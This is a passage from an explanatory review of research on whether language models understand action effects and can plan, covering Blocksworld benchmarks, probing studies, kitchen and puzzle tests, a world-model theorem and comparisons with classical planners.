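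If a system plans worse after its actions are renamed, it may have relied on the old names to retrieve a remembered plan. But the old names may also have helped it apply the rules correctly, even with the full rules in the prompt, because names carry information about effects. An English speaker can infer from "unstack C from A" that C will no longer be on A, but can't infer this from a made-up word. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can describe a state, name one of the renamed actions, and ask which properties hold afterwards. If the answers are wrong, the old names were probably helping with the effects. If the answers are right but the plans are still bad, the system can use the effects one action at a time, and the renaming more likely kept it from retrieving a remembered plan or made its search harder.

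## Whether language models know what actions change

Questions that require no search for a plan can test a language model's knowledge of actions separately from its planning. This knowledge involves three abilities, and a model can fail at one without failing at the others: determining whether an action is possible in a state, identifying which properties the action changes, and tracking the state correctly over many actions. *ActionReasoningBench* tests these abilities in separate categories.

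### What GPT-4's failed plans lacked

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University looked for such gaps in Blocksworld plans written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Most failed plans contained an action that the hand could not take at that point. The researchers then rescored the plans under easier rules that ignored delete effects, preconditions or both.

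Three faulty plans for the usual three-block problem, where C starts on A, illustrate what this rescoring can detect.

| Faulty plan | Delete effects ignored | Preconditions ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | works | works | works |
| Pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | fails | works | works |
| Unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C | fails | fails | fails |

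The plan in the top row fails because the hand is still holding C. The plan in the middle row never uncovers A. Every action in the bottom row is possible, but the plan stops before A is on B. When both rules are ignored, the final state contains everything that held at the start plus everything the actions add, so a plan can fail only if part of the goal is missing at the start and no action adds it.

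A substantial share of GPT-4's plans still missed the goal under these most lenient rules. Those plans lacked an action that would produce part of the goal, which is a more basic fault than forgetting a precondition or deletion. The rescoring can't show why a model made a particular mistake. A model might write the plan in the top row because it has wrongly learned that unstacking leaves the hand free, or because it has learned the correct effect but failed to keep track of the hand's state.

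### Asking about actions directly

In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM (2024) put the questions directly to 22 language models and to OpenAI's o1 models, which write long reasoning before they answer. The researchers generated the questions from PDDL descriptions of 13 domains, so a program could compute the correct answers. The models read the state and some of the rules in ordinary English and had to infer the exact preconditions and effects.

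Three of the seven tasks in *ACPBench* match the three abilities. In the table, the trading question comes from the benchmark, and the Blocksworld questions illustrate the other two tasks.

| Ability | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an action is possible | Eight people each have one item. Zoe has the guitar and Dave has the ice skates. Can they trade these? | Yes |
| What it changes | C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The hand unstacks C from A. Is A clear now? | Yes |
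| The state over many actions | From the same start, can the hand pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B? | No, because C is still on A when the hand should pick up A |

Kokel and colleagues based their questions about changes on four groups of properties: those that become true, become false, stay true and stay false. A model that can identify an action's effects but not what the action leaves unchanged will therefore get some of these questions wrong.

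The multiple-choice questions about sequences always have the same four options: the sequence contains an action that doesn't exist in the domain, it contains an action that isn't possible when its turn comes, every action is possible in turn but the sequence doesn't reach the goal, or the sequence is a valid plan.

These are the multiple-choice scores of four models that received two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Guessing would score 25%.

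| Model | Whether an action is possible | What it changes | Judging a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 7B (IBM) | 30% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 89% | 90% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 87% | 94% | 63% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 95% | 96% | 63% |

The largest models of 2024 were usually right about single actions but much worse at judging sequences. Small errors add up over a sequence, which may explain part of the difference. On yes-or-no questions about sequences, o1-preview scored 90%, so some of its multiple-choice errors may come from confusing the kinds of fault. The comparison favours o1-preview, which used an average of about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question, while the ordinary models were limited to 1,024. Each score is based on about 130 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

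Training on such questions helps, even in unfamiliar domains. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small IBM model, on questions from eight domains and tested it on the other five. Its multiple-choice scores rose from 28% to 82% on what an action changes, from 14% to 62% on whether an action is possible, and from 26% to 54% on judging sequences. The model had learned something about applying rules it had just read, beyond memorizing facts about particular domains. It also got better at writing Blocksworld plans.

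A follow-up, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), removed the answer options, so that a model has to produce the information a planner would need. For example, it might have to say which actions are possible at the start of the three-block problem. Only two of the 18 are: unstacking C from A and picking up B. The 2026 conference version reports that, with few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, including reasoning models. It concludes that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible.

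That conclusion may be too strong. GPT-4o answered 97% of the yes-or-no questions about single actions correctly. If it judged each of 18 actions with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only 58% of the time. A low score on complete lists is therefore compatible with good knowledge of each action. Errors in the list are still a serious problem for planning, because a search that omits a possible action may miss the only plan, and one that includes an impossible action may return a plan that fails.

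### Knowledge that the output does not show

A model may also have information that its answers don't reveal. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (June 2026), Emami, Qiang and Graf looked for such information inside the network. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on action sequences from Blocksworld with three to five blocks and from a simple delivery domain. In the main version, each training example gave a goal, an initial state and the actions, but not the states in between.

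Researchers compared three kinds of training data: random sequences of possible actions, random sequences that never return to an earlier state, and plans from a classical planner. After training, the models wrote valid plans for about 99% of new problems of the same size.

The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step and added every candidate next action, one at a time, including impossible ones. They recorded the probability the model gave each action and the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of activations. If a probe predicts the fact accurately, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

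The probes distinguished possible from impossible actions almost perfectly, whichever data the model was trained on. The results differed for the model's probabilities. This table shows how often a model gave every possible next action a higher probability than every impossible one.

| Training data | Blocksworld | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 80% | 82% |
| Random sequences without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
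| Plans from a planner | 9% | 4% |

A likely reason is that a model trained on a planner's output learns to predict what the planner would do. That output contains neither impossible actions nor possible but pointless ones, so training gives the model little basis for ranking one kind above the other. The model's output probabilities are therefore a poor test of whether it has learned the actions' preconditions.

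The probes were less successful with state properties. They could detect whether the hand was empty but did poorly at detecting which block was on which, which is what Blocksworld goals specify. Emami and colleagues think this may be partly because some properties are rarely true, which makes it harder to train a probe for them. Overall, the probes only partly recovered what the researchers call a world model, meaning the properties of each state and the actions possible there.

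They also tested the Blocksworld models on problems with six to ten blocks. Models trained on a planner's plans reached the goal in 59% of the six-block problems but only 6% of the ten-block problems. Those trained on plain random sequences never reached the goal, although between 51% and 72% of their sequences contained no impossible action. Probes could still read from the activations of all these models whether an action was possible, so information about preconditions was evidently not enough to produce a plan. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the plan would change, so this information may not have influenced the choice of actions.

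### Losing track of the state

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, June 2026) studies agents that keep a written record of the state. At each step, one call to a language model chooses an action and another updates the record. A third call checks the action, but the check doesn't affect what happens. A simulator carries out the action and calculates the true state, so the researchers can compare it with the record. The paper's "world model" is this written record, which may differ from what the network represents internally.

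The agents had to move objects between rooms and containers, find a way through locked doors, or call software tools that needed the results of earlier calls. Song and Cai varied how many things an agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. They ran the main test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 times for each of 16 combinations.

In the object-moving task, the agent always succeeded at the smallest state size, 5 on the researchers' scale, and never at 20 or above. In a finer test, the drop came at about 14. With the same method, it came at about 10 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai write that the drop comes at larger state sizes for stronger models, but GPT-4o mini is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4o.

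They then examined failed runs near the boundary to see what went wrong first. They counted the state as lost once the record's average agreement with the true state over several recent steps fell below half. Depending on the task and model, the state was lost before the first impossible action in 71–78% of these runs, at the same step in 22–26%, and afterwards in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. For Haiku in the object-moving task, agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 39% at that action.

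This is good evidence that a faulty record usually comes before an impossible action in agents of this design, but it doesn't prove that the record causes the action. An experimenter could test that by correcting the record partway through a run and seeing whether the agent recovers.

The sharp boundary is weaker evidence for a special kind of collapse, because a small decline in accuracy per step can also cause a sharp drop in success. Song and Cai argue that if errors simply accumulated, success would decline gradually as tasks became harder. But an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes forty steps without an error 67% of the time, and at 95% it does so only 13% of the time. Song and Cai also chose the object-moving task for their main tests because a pilot study had shown a sharp drop there.

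### Errors in a simulated kitchen

The third study from June 2026, *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), tested newer models on 100 cooking tasks. Each model had to write out every action for a household robot in advance. A simulator with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects then carried out the plan and recorded two types of error. An *immediate failure* is an action whose preconditions don't hold. A *latent failure* doesn't stop the plan but spoils the result or creates a danger, as when the robot cuts raw chicken and then uses the unwashed board for salad.

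| Model | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 85% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 96% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 99% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 99% | 46% |

Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced only 17 plans without any error.

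The most common immediate failures came from overlooking the limits of the robot's body. The robot can hold only one thing, but models' plans had it grab an egg while it was holding a bowl. This is the same mistake as trying to pick up B with C still in the hand. Recipes are written for people with two hands and rarely mention when a hand becomes free, so a model that relies on them could easily make this mistake. Lu and colleagues also found errors about the current state, such as opening a fridge that was already open, and about what can be done with an object, such as pouring a solid. A few plans referred to objects or actions that didn't exist.

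The most common latent failure was missing how contamination spreads from one object to another. Models also omitted steps that recipes leave unstated, such as washing dirty eggs, or didn't turn off the oven once the dish was ready. A classical planner could make the same mistakes if its goal included only the finished dish. The chicken contaminates the board, but cutting vegetables doesn't require a clean board, so no precondition fails.

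Lu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt for GPT-5.4. Telling it to predict the state changes before each action reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures about the same. Telling it to check for hazards halved latent failures, from 1.11 to 0.55 per plan, but had little effect on immediate ones. The weights were the same each time, so GPT-5.4 must have known more about the effects of its actions than its original plans suggested. The drop in latent failures is harder to interpret, because instructions on what to look for may also supply some of the missing knowledge.

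Predicting an action's result helps only if the prediction is accurate. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent perfect predictions, unreliable ones or none. The agent chose the right action more often with perfect predictions than with none, and less often with unreliable predictions than with none.

### Whether reaching many goals requires a model

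Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals with several steps must know what its actions change.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one particular state to another. This is an action model that allows for chance. Their proof shows how to calculate it from an agent's policy, under these premises:

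- The world has finitely many states, every state can be reached from every other, and the rules never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and can observe the whole state.
- The agent receives a goal and chooses an action based on the goal and what has happened so far. It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
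- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A δ of 0 means that it does as well as possible, and a δ of 1 guarantees nothing.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works or how it learned.

To see how the method extracts a probability, suppose that a robot hand succeeds in picking up block B nine times out of ten. An observer who doesn't know this can find it out just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices:

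1. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed. The hand will try to pick up B 100 times, starting from the same situation each time. The agent can bet on at most r successes or on more than r. Each bet requires a different opening action, so the agent has to commit itself before the attempts begin.
2. The observer starts with a low r. More than 10 successes are almost certain, so a competent agent bets on that.
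3. The observer raises r and asks again. At 90, "at most 90" becomes the more likely outcome, and the agent switches its bet.
4. The switch shows that the median number of successes is about 90, so the probability of picking up B must be about 0.9.

An agent that isn't quite optimal may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate P̂ is still limited:

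|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 15 percentage points for goals with up to 10 subgoals, and at most about 4.5 points for goals with up to 100. An agent that can reach longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world.

In Blocksworld every outcome is certain, so P is always 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero. One of the two bets is then impossible to win, so an agent with any guaranteed chance of success must choose the other.

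The result does not extend to agents whose goals depend only on the outcome of their next action. Such an agent can act optimally if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

They also tried the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the premise about competence. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe, though the estimates from randomized agents are less accurate.

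The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An impossibly large table of the right action for every goal and history would also meet the premises, and the observer could extract the probabilities from it in the same way. The theorem does not apply to the six-entry policy for the three-block problem, because that policy can reach only one goal.

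Language models meet some of these premises better than others. They can take a goal and a history as input, and the 2026 extension covers the randomness in how they generate text. But many real tasks violate the premise that every state can be reached from every other. In SIMMER's kitchen, for example, no action can undo the contamination of a salad.

The premise about competence is the hardest to meet. Song and Cai's agents always failed when the state was large enough. If success was possible at that size, δ was 1 and the theorem implies nothing. The planners that Emami and colleagues trained come closer to meeting the premise, with about 99% success on small Blocksworld problems. But each of those problems had a single final state as its goal, and success on them doesn't guarantee success on the long either-or goals in the proof.

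When the prompt contains the rules, the agent in the theorem is the language model together with its prompt. An observer who works out the effects of actions from the agent's choices may therefore be recovering what the user wrote.

A model that does not meet the premises may still know what actions change. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can have an accurate model of its world and still plan badly with it. Emami and colleagues provide a partial example. Using probes, they could still distinguish possible actions from impossible ones in networks that had stopped reaching their goals.

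## Whether language models produce plans that work

A language model can answer questions about single actions well and still write plans that fail, so researchers also test complete plans. A program can score these plans easily, but the scores are harder to interpret because a model may have remembered a valid plan, searched for one by working out the effects of actions, or followed a strategy that works for every problem in the domain. The main results also disagree. In 2026, one team reported that the best model had beaten the winners of the latest planning competition, while another found that most plans failed.

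### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

Early claims about planning by language models mostly rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model has planned or has retrieved stored knowledge. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) instead uses two domains from automated planning, Blocksworld and Logistics, in the latter of which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. A program generates each problem in PDDL and translates it into English. The prompt lists the actions and their rules, shows one solved problem and presents a new one. Another program extracts the model's plan and checks it with a validator. The model has to produce a plan in two of the benchmark's eight kinds of task. The other six test related skills, such as predicting the result of a plan or revising it after an unexpected change.

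In one example, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan had six because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. The plan is valid, but the extra actions suggest that GPT-4 may have been following a routine of moving every block to the table before stacking any.

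*PlanBench* also includes obfuscated versions of both domains, in which misleading words or random strings replace the original names. Researchers call the Blocksworld version *Mystery Blocksworld*. In it, the rule for unstacking might become a rule for when the model can "feast" on an object.

GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, did poorly at writing plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the names were obfuscated. Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues stated their conclusion in their titles. An earlier version of the *PlanBench* paper, from 2022, was called *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and a 2024 position paper was called *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in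 LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, where LLM-Modulo means that outside programs check the plans. The tests were good evidence that the models of the time rarely wrote valid plans once the names were unfamiliar, but they could not establish that language models in general lack the ability to plan.

Later in 2024, the group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, it performed markedly better but was still unreliable on larger and obfuscated problems. When Blocksworld problems had no solution, an early version, o1-preview, recognised this only 27% of the time. A planner can show that a small problem has no solution by exploring every reachable state without finding the goal. A system that remembers plans or follows a routine for building towers has no such check, and can always write a plan, whether or not it works. Poor results on unsolvable problems are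 therefore evidence that a model isn't searching systematically, even if it solves most of the solvable ones.

### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on progressively larger versions of four puzzles. Its best-known results come from the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

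Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was almost always right with five discs, which take 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves, and fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Scores did not improve, and they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Since an algorithm removes the need to search, this suggests that the models are weak at following a procedure or tracking the state. But the models may already have known the algorithm, which many programming courses teach. It moves all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves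 the rest on top of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. Providing the algorithm made no real difference there either.

A constant error rate per move cannot fully explain the collapse. If a model that solves the five-disc puzzle 95% of the time were equally reliable on each move of a larger puzzle, about 94% of its attempts would get through the first 40 moves without a mistake. With eight discs, however, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. Mistakes must therefore be more frequent in larger puzzles, perhaps because the model has more discs to track.

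Critics thought the models had reached their output limit. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) reported that some models had cut their lists of moves short and remarked that the pattern continued. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for about twelve discs. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts in the revised version that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models still stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That may explain why a list is unfinished, but not why it contains a wrong move a sixth of the way through.

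Lawsen also asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The test shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out, because a programmer can write this program without working out where any disc is.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length directly on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed with about eight discs or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four discs, and mostly moved discs back and forth without breaking a rule. Long answers were therefore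 not the only problem, although this set-up adds another difficulty, because in each request the model has to work out from the position of the discs how far the procedure has got.

The critics were right that some versions of another Apple puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original study included unsolvable versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and gave the models zero for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these versions when they revised the paper, and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

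Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This may be because a boat for four allows a simple routine, in which two complete pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings, and no actor is ever without their own agent. A boat for three doesn't allow this routine because it can carry only one complete pair, which would have to bring it straight back. The pairs therefore have to split up, and the solver has to search for a safe order.

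### A contest with classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* compared language models with classical planners (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025; revised in 2026 to include newer models). It used much larger problems than those in *PlanBench*, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. The study's Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions.

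The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems in each, so that no model could have seen the answers. Each model received the domain and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not run code or use other tools. VAL, a standard validator, checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. They included LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, the winner of the competition's satisficing planning track.

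The researchers also made a version of each problem with all the names replaced by random strings. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain each system solved. Renaming does not affect the classical planners.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
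| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (taking passengers by lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
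| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Older models did far worse. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names and none after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans are hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models cannot plan.

Gemini's higher total is weaker evidence that it plans better than a classical planner, because its whole lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern many times. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems, LAMA 171 and Gemini 156. Chance could also account for differences of a few problems, because each model had only one attempt. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems after renaming, which should not have made any of them easier.

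In the Spanner domain, the agent walks down a corridor to a gate with loose nuts. It can't walk back, and each spanner works only once. Someone who understands this will pick up every spanner on the way. The domain is difficult for LAMA's heuristics because delete relaxation ignores the fact that tightening a nut uses up the spanner. In the relaxed problem, one spanner is enough for all the nuts, so the heuristics do little to guide the planner to collect more before the agent has walked past them.

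Blocksworld also favours a system that knows a good strategy. With 477 blocks, the four lifted actions yield 455,058 grounded ones, which makes searching slow. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This strategy needs no search, but Gemini still has to keep track of the blocks while writing out a long plan.

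A model can fail even in a domain with a simple strategy if the problems are large enough. In Miconic, the lift can take passengers to their floors one at a time. Both classical planners solved all 45 problems, which have up to 470 passengers, while Gemini failed nine. It probably made a tracking error or ran out of tokens, since finding a valid plan takes little search. GPT-5, however, produced one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions. Sokoban is difficult because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so the agent has to look ahead. Both models solved only a third of the problems.

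Gemini solved 14 fewer problems after renaming, and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised the renamed Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four, so recognition does not seem to explain its high score. Gemini could have recognised a domain without writing so, but it most likely solved many of the renamed problems by working out what the actions do from the rules in the prompt.

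Gemini wrote far more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The classical planners often needed only seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems with the original names, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use several orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

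Success on these problems doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, since even the newer GPT-5.4 wrote mostly faulty plans for SIMMER's simulated kitchen.

### Eight tiles on a small board

GPT-5 did much worse on the 8-puzzle, a children's toy with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3-by-3 grid. The solver slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, and none is more than 31 moves from the solution. A classical planner could examine all of them in about a second.

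*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the same 50 puzzles without tools. With only the rules in the prompt, GPT-5-Thinking solved 8%. Three worked examples raised this to 22%, and three examples of a simple search with a heuristic raised it to 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, solved none. Many attempts ended with an illegal move.

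The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed. Each attempt continued from the last valid position, and in one version the prompt identified the mistake and gave the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% this way. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves.

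In the last test, a program took over part of the state tracking. Before each move, it showed the model the current board, the previous move and the valid moves, from which the model had to choose one. No model solved any puzzle within the 50-move limit. GPT-5-Thinking always returned to an earlier position, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version, usually avoided this, but its roughly 47 moves per puzzle brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places in total.

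Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are valid. That is probably true, but the test also made planning harder. The model could not keep a plan from one move to the next, and it saw only the previous move, so it had no record of the positions to avoid. It had to choose each move as if from a policy. Like hill-climbing, this can get stuck, because solving the 8-puzzle often requires temporarily moving a tile out of its place. A planner that found a new shortest solution before every move would still succeed, so the result shows that none of the models could do this reliably, but not that they would fail if they could write down a plan and follow it.

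### Agents that could have planned first

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let models choose between planning first and acting at once. Their 50 tasks come from five domains, including two new ones about assigning internet traffic to servers and hospital patients to beds. Forty tasks have a solution, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and ten have none. The researchers gave the models the rules in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL description.

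In the *offline* tests, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the *online* tests, it acted step by step and could look up the rules or the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. The models did worse online than offline, although acting online need not be harder, because an agent could read the whole task, write a complete plan and then carry it out.

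| Model | Best offline result | Best online result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 13% |

These figures are for the best of six prompting methods offline and the best of three kinds of agent online. Averaged over all the methods and agents, the models solved 38% of the solvable tasks offline and 21% online. Most failures involved an action whose preconditions did not hold. Online, the agents could have caught most of these mistakes by checking the current state, but they did so before only about 7% of their actions.

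Elaborate methods didn't help much. In *Tree of Thoughts*, the model proposes several continuations of a plan, scores them and keeps the best. This resembles heuristic search, but the model itself supplies the states and the estimates. Tree of Thoughts used 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success of three of the four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 58% to 78%, but with only 40 tasks, no difference between methods was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

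Like o1-preview, the models nearly always wrote a plan, whether or not the task was solvable. They recognised that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks, and many of those 32 came from a single task in which a robot's two grippers could never pick anything up. They declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

As with River Crossing, the number of actions did not predict difficulty well. The robot with two grippers needs up to 29 actions to carry balls between rooms, but it repeats the same few actions, and at least one combination of model and method solved every solvable task. The Blocksworld tasks need at most 14 actions, but no combination solved more than 63% of them.

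### How far the results conflict

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report the most negative results about agents. Their paper, from October 2026, is the most recent, but its models are older than most of those in the other studies. They chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. Their results are therefore not evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail.

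| Study | Model | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, direct request | 2–63 actions, five domains | 58% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | up to more than 1,000 actions, eight domains | 6% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | GPT-5 | the same | 57% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | the same | 68% |
| Schepanowski and Ling | GPT-5-Thinking, rules only | 8-puzzle, at most 31 moves | 8% |
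| Schepanowski and Ling | GPT-5-Thinking, examples of search | the same | 30% |

On the same problems, GPT-4.1 scored 6% and GPT-5 scored 57%, so much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of model. Problem size also matters, since GPT-4o, like GPT-4.1 an OpenAI model without long reasoning, did well on tasks that were mostly much smaller. The prompt can also make a large difference, as it did on the 8-puzzle.

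The gap between GPT-5's results on the 8-puzzle and in the contest with classical planners is harder to explain. One reason may be that moving one tile disturbs others, so it is difficult to finish part of the puzzle without having to undo it later. Sokoban has a similar difficulty, and GPT-5 solved 33% of those problems, close to its best first-attempt score on the 8-puzzle. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24% of the Sokoban problems and at most 2% of the 8-puzzles, so this can't be the whole explanation. The prompts also differed, and 50 puzzles is a small sample.

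Recalling complete plans explains little of the models' recent success, because the contest problems were new and many of their plans run to hundreds of actions. Recall could still explain correct answers to small, widely published problems. The use of learned routines fits more of the evidence. Models did well on problems that have a routine solution, even very large ones, and poorly on some tiny problems that don't. They also made mistakes when they knew the routine, as with the Towers of Hanoi, but had to track many objects over many moves.

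The best evidence for planning from action effects comes from the four renamed domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise. Because the names were meaningless, the model could learn what an action does only from the preconditions and effects in the prompt. It may have used them to search for each plan, or to work out a routine for the whole domain and then apply it. Renaming can't show which it did, since both methods would work equally well under any names. Corrêa and colleagues did not try the more direct test of changing an action's effects so that the usual routine fails.

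## How a neural network can combine goal and action effects internally

To find out how a network chooses the actions in a plan, researchers have looked inside networks for the goal, the stored knowledge of what actions do, and the step that combines them. The clearest results come from small networks trained only to find paths on a map. These networks are *transformers*, the type behind nearly all current language models. Because the researchers know the whole map, they can compare it with the network's weights.

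Path-finding is a simple form of planning. Each node on the map is a state, each arrow is an action that turns one state into another, and the target node is the goal. On a map of Blocksworld, a node is a complete arrangement of the blocks, and an arrow joins two arrangements if moving one block turns the first into the second.

### Two tables in the weights
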